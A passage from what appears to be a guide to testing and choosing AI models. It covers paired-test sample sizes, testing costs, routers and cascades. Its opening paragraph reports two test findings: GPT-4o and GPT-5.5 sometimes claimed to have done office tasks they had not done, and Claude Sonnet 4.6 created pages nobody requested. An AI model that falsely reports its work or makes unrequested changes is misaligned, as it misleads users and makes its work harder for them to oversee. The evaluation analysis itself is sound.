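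A private test can also reveal differences in behaviour that a total score would hide. On 49 office tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 each changed nothing in more than half of their runs. GPT-4o claimed in 14 of those runs that it had done the work, and GPT-5.5 in two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far more and never made such a claim, but it used nearly five times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and created pages nobody had requested. Each model did each task once, and the testers haven't yet checked whether the changes were correct. Even so, a buyer can see from these results that GPT-4o needs supervision for false reports and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unrequested changes.

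A model's test results can depend on the instructions it is given. When Grynets and colleagues rewrote the descriptions that three models used to sort messages, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on the weakest model, fell by 3.4 on the second and stayed the same on the third. They therefore advise trying another model before spending time on the wording.

A small office that tests models on its own finished jobs should include some dull ones and write down beforehand what counts as success. Whoever marks the results shouldn't know which model produced each one. The office should also record the cost, the waiting time and every time a model overstepped, since the utility formula requires more than a success rate.

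### How many tasks are enough

The most efficient comparison is a paired one, in which both models do the same tasks. Let *d* be the share of tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds, and δ the difference between their success rates. The number of tasks needed is then about

*n* ≈ 7.84(*d* − δ²) / δ².

We can see why by scoring each task 1 if only the first model succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The scores have mean δ and variance *d* − δ², so the standard error over *n* tasks is √((*d* − δ²)/*n*). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%), and 2.8² is 7.84.

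The update discussed earlier raised a model's success rate from 80% to 85%. The old version alone succeeded on 6.4% of tasks, the negative flips, and the new version alone succeeded on 11.4%. Their sum, *d*, is 0.178 and their difference, δ, is 0.05, so the formula gives about 550 tasks. If the two versions did different tasks, each would need about 900. With the same *d*, about 130 tasks are enough for a 10-point gap, but a 2-point gap needs nearly 3,500.

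Few offices have 550 tasks with known answers, but a smaller test is still useful. Fifty tasks will usually reveal a gap of 15 to 20 points. If the models disagree on only six tasks and the same model wins all six, the result is significant, because that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A single serious overstep shows that a model can overstep, but finding none is only weak evidence that it won't. Large differences in cost and speed also show up quickly.

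Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Grynets and colleagues ran their three chatbot finalists on five scenarios, three times each. All three passed every run, with average correctness of 99.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 98.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 97.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team chose Terra and calculated an 83% chance that it really had the highest average. That figure is probably too high, because 15 runs on five scenarios are weak evidence of how a model would do on other scenarios. The team calls the choice provisional. Haiku was nearly two seconds faster, which would have been an equally good reason to choose it.

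A small gap between two models can also reverse when an experiment is repeated. In the team's simulations, when the true gap was half the normal variation between runs, two identical experiments put different models ahead a third of the time. The team therefore accepts a difference only if it exceeds the combined ranges of both models' repeated scores. This rule prevents most false alarms, but the ranges widen as runs accumulate, so more data makes a real difference harder to detect. With five or more repeats, an ordinary significance test is much better.

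How much testing is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Marking 550 answers from each of two models takes about 18 hours at a minute per answer, and costs about $1,100 at $60 an hour. A five-point gain in accuracy is worth 10 cents a task to the shop and $5 a task to the consultancy. Even if the test leads to a better choice, the consultancy would need 220 tasks to recover the cost of testing. The shop would need 11,000, so it should pick the cheapest model that looks good enough.

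### Choosing a model for each request

A user can send different requests to different models. Switchcraft, the router that Agarwal and colleagues built for agents' tool calls, uses a small classifier to estimate each of eight models' chances of handling a request, then picks the cheapest suitable one. If the classifier predicts that all eight will fail, Switchcraft returns the request so that the agent can ask the user for clarification or try the most expensive model anyway.

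The choice of model mattered for 58.8% of the test requests, which some models got right and others got wrong. By choosing among several models, the router got 78.3% of all requests right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. A perfect router would have reached 85.7%, because no model got the rest right.

The gains were less clear on longer tasks run to completion in a simulated environment, where GPT-5.4 alone did better than the router at 3.8 times the cost. Training the router also required all eight models' answers to about 78,000 requests, which is more than most companies could collect and mark. A router trained on conversations instead of tool calls was 5.3 points less accurate, so a ready-made router may not suit a company's work.

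Whether the consultancy gains from routing tasks between A and C depends on how well the router can separate easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy and both models succeed on 96% of them, while on the hard half A succeeds on 88% and C on 64%. Sending the easy tasks to C and the hard ones to A keeps the success rate at A's 92% and cuts the average cost to about $1.03. If oversteps are spread evenly, utility rises from $89.00 with A alone to about $90.40. If the router instead splits the tasks at random, utility falls to about $84.40, slightly less than using B for everything.

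A cascade sends every request to a cheap model first and passes it on to a large model if the first model's confidence is low. Zellinger and Thomson found that, if waiting time didn't matter, the large model alone was generally better than a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B. This model did worse on its own than a smaller Llama model but was much better at detecting its own mistakes. With it as the first stage, the cascade gave better results than the large model alone in most of the scenarios they tried, even when an error cost as much as $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B also marked the answers in the experiment, which may have slightly inflated its results, although it was given the correct solutions for marking.

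Someone without a trained router can approximate one by hand, using C for the kinds of job it has always done well and A for the rest.
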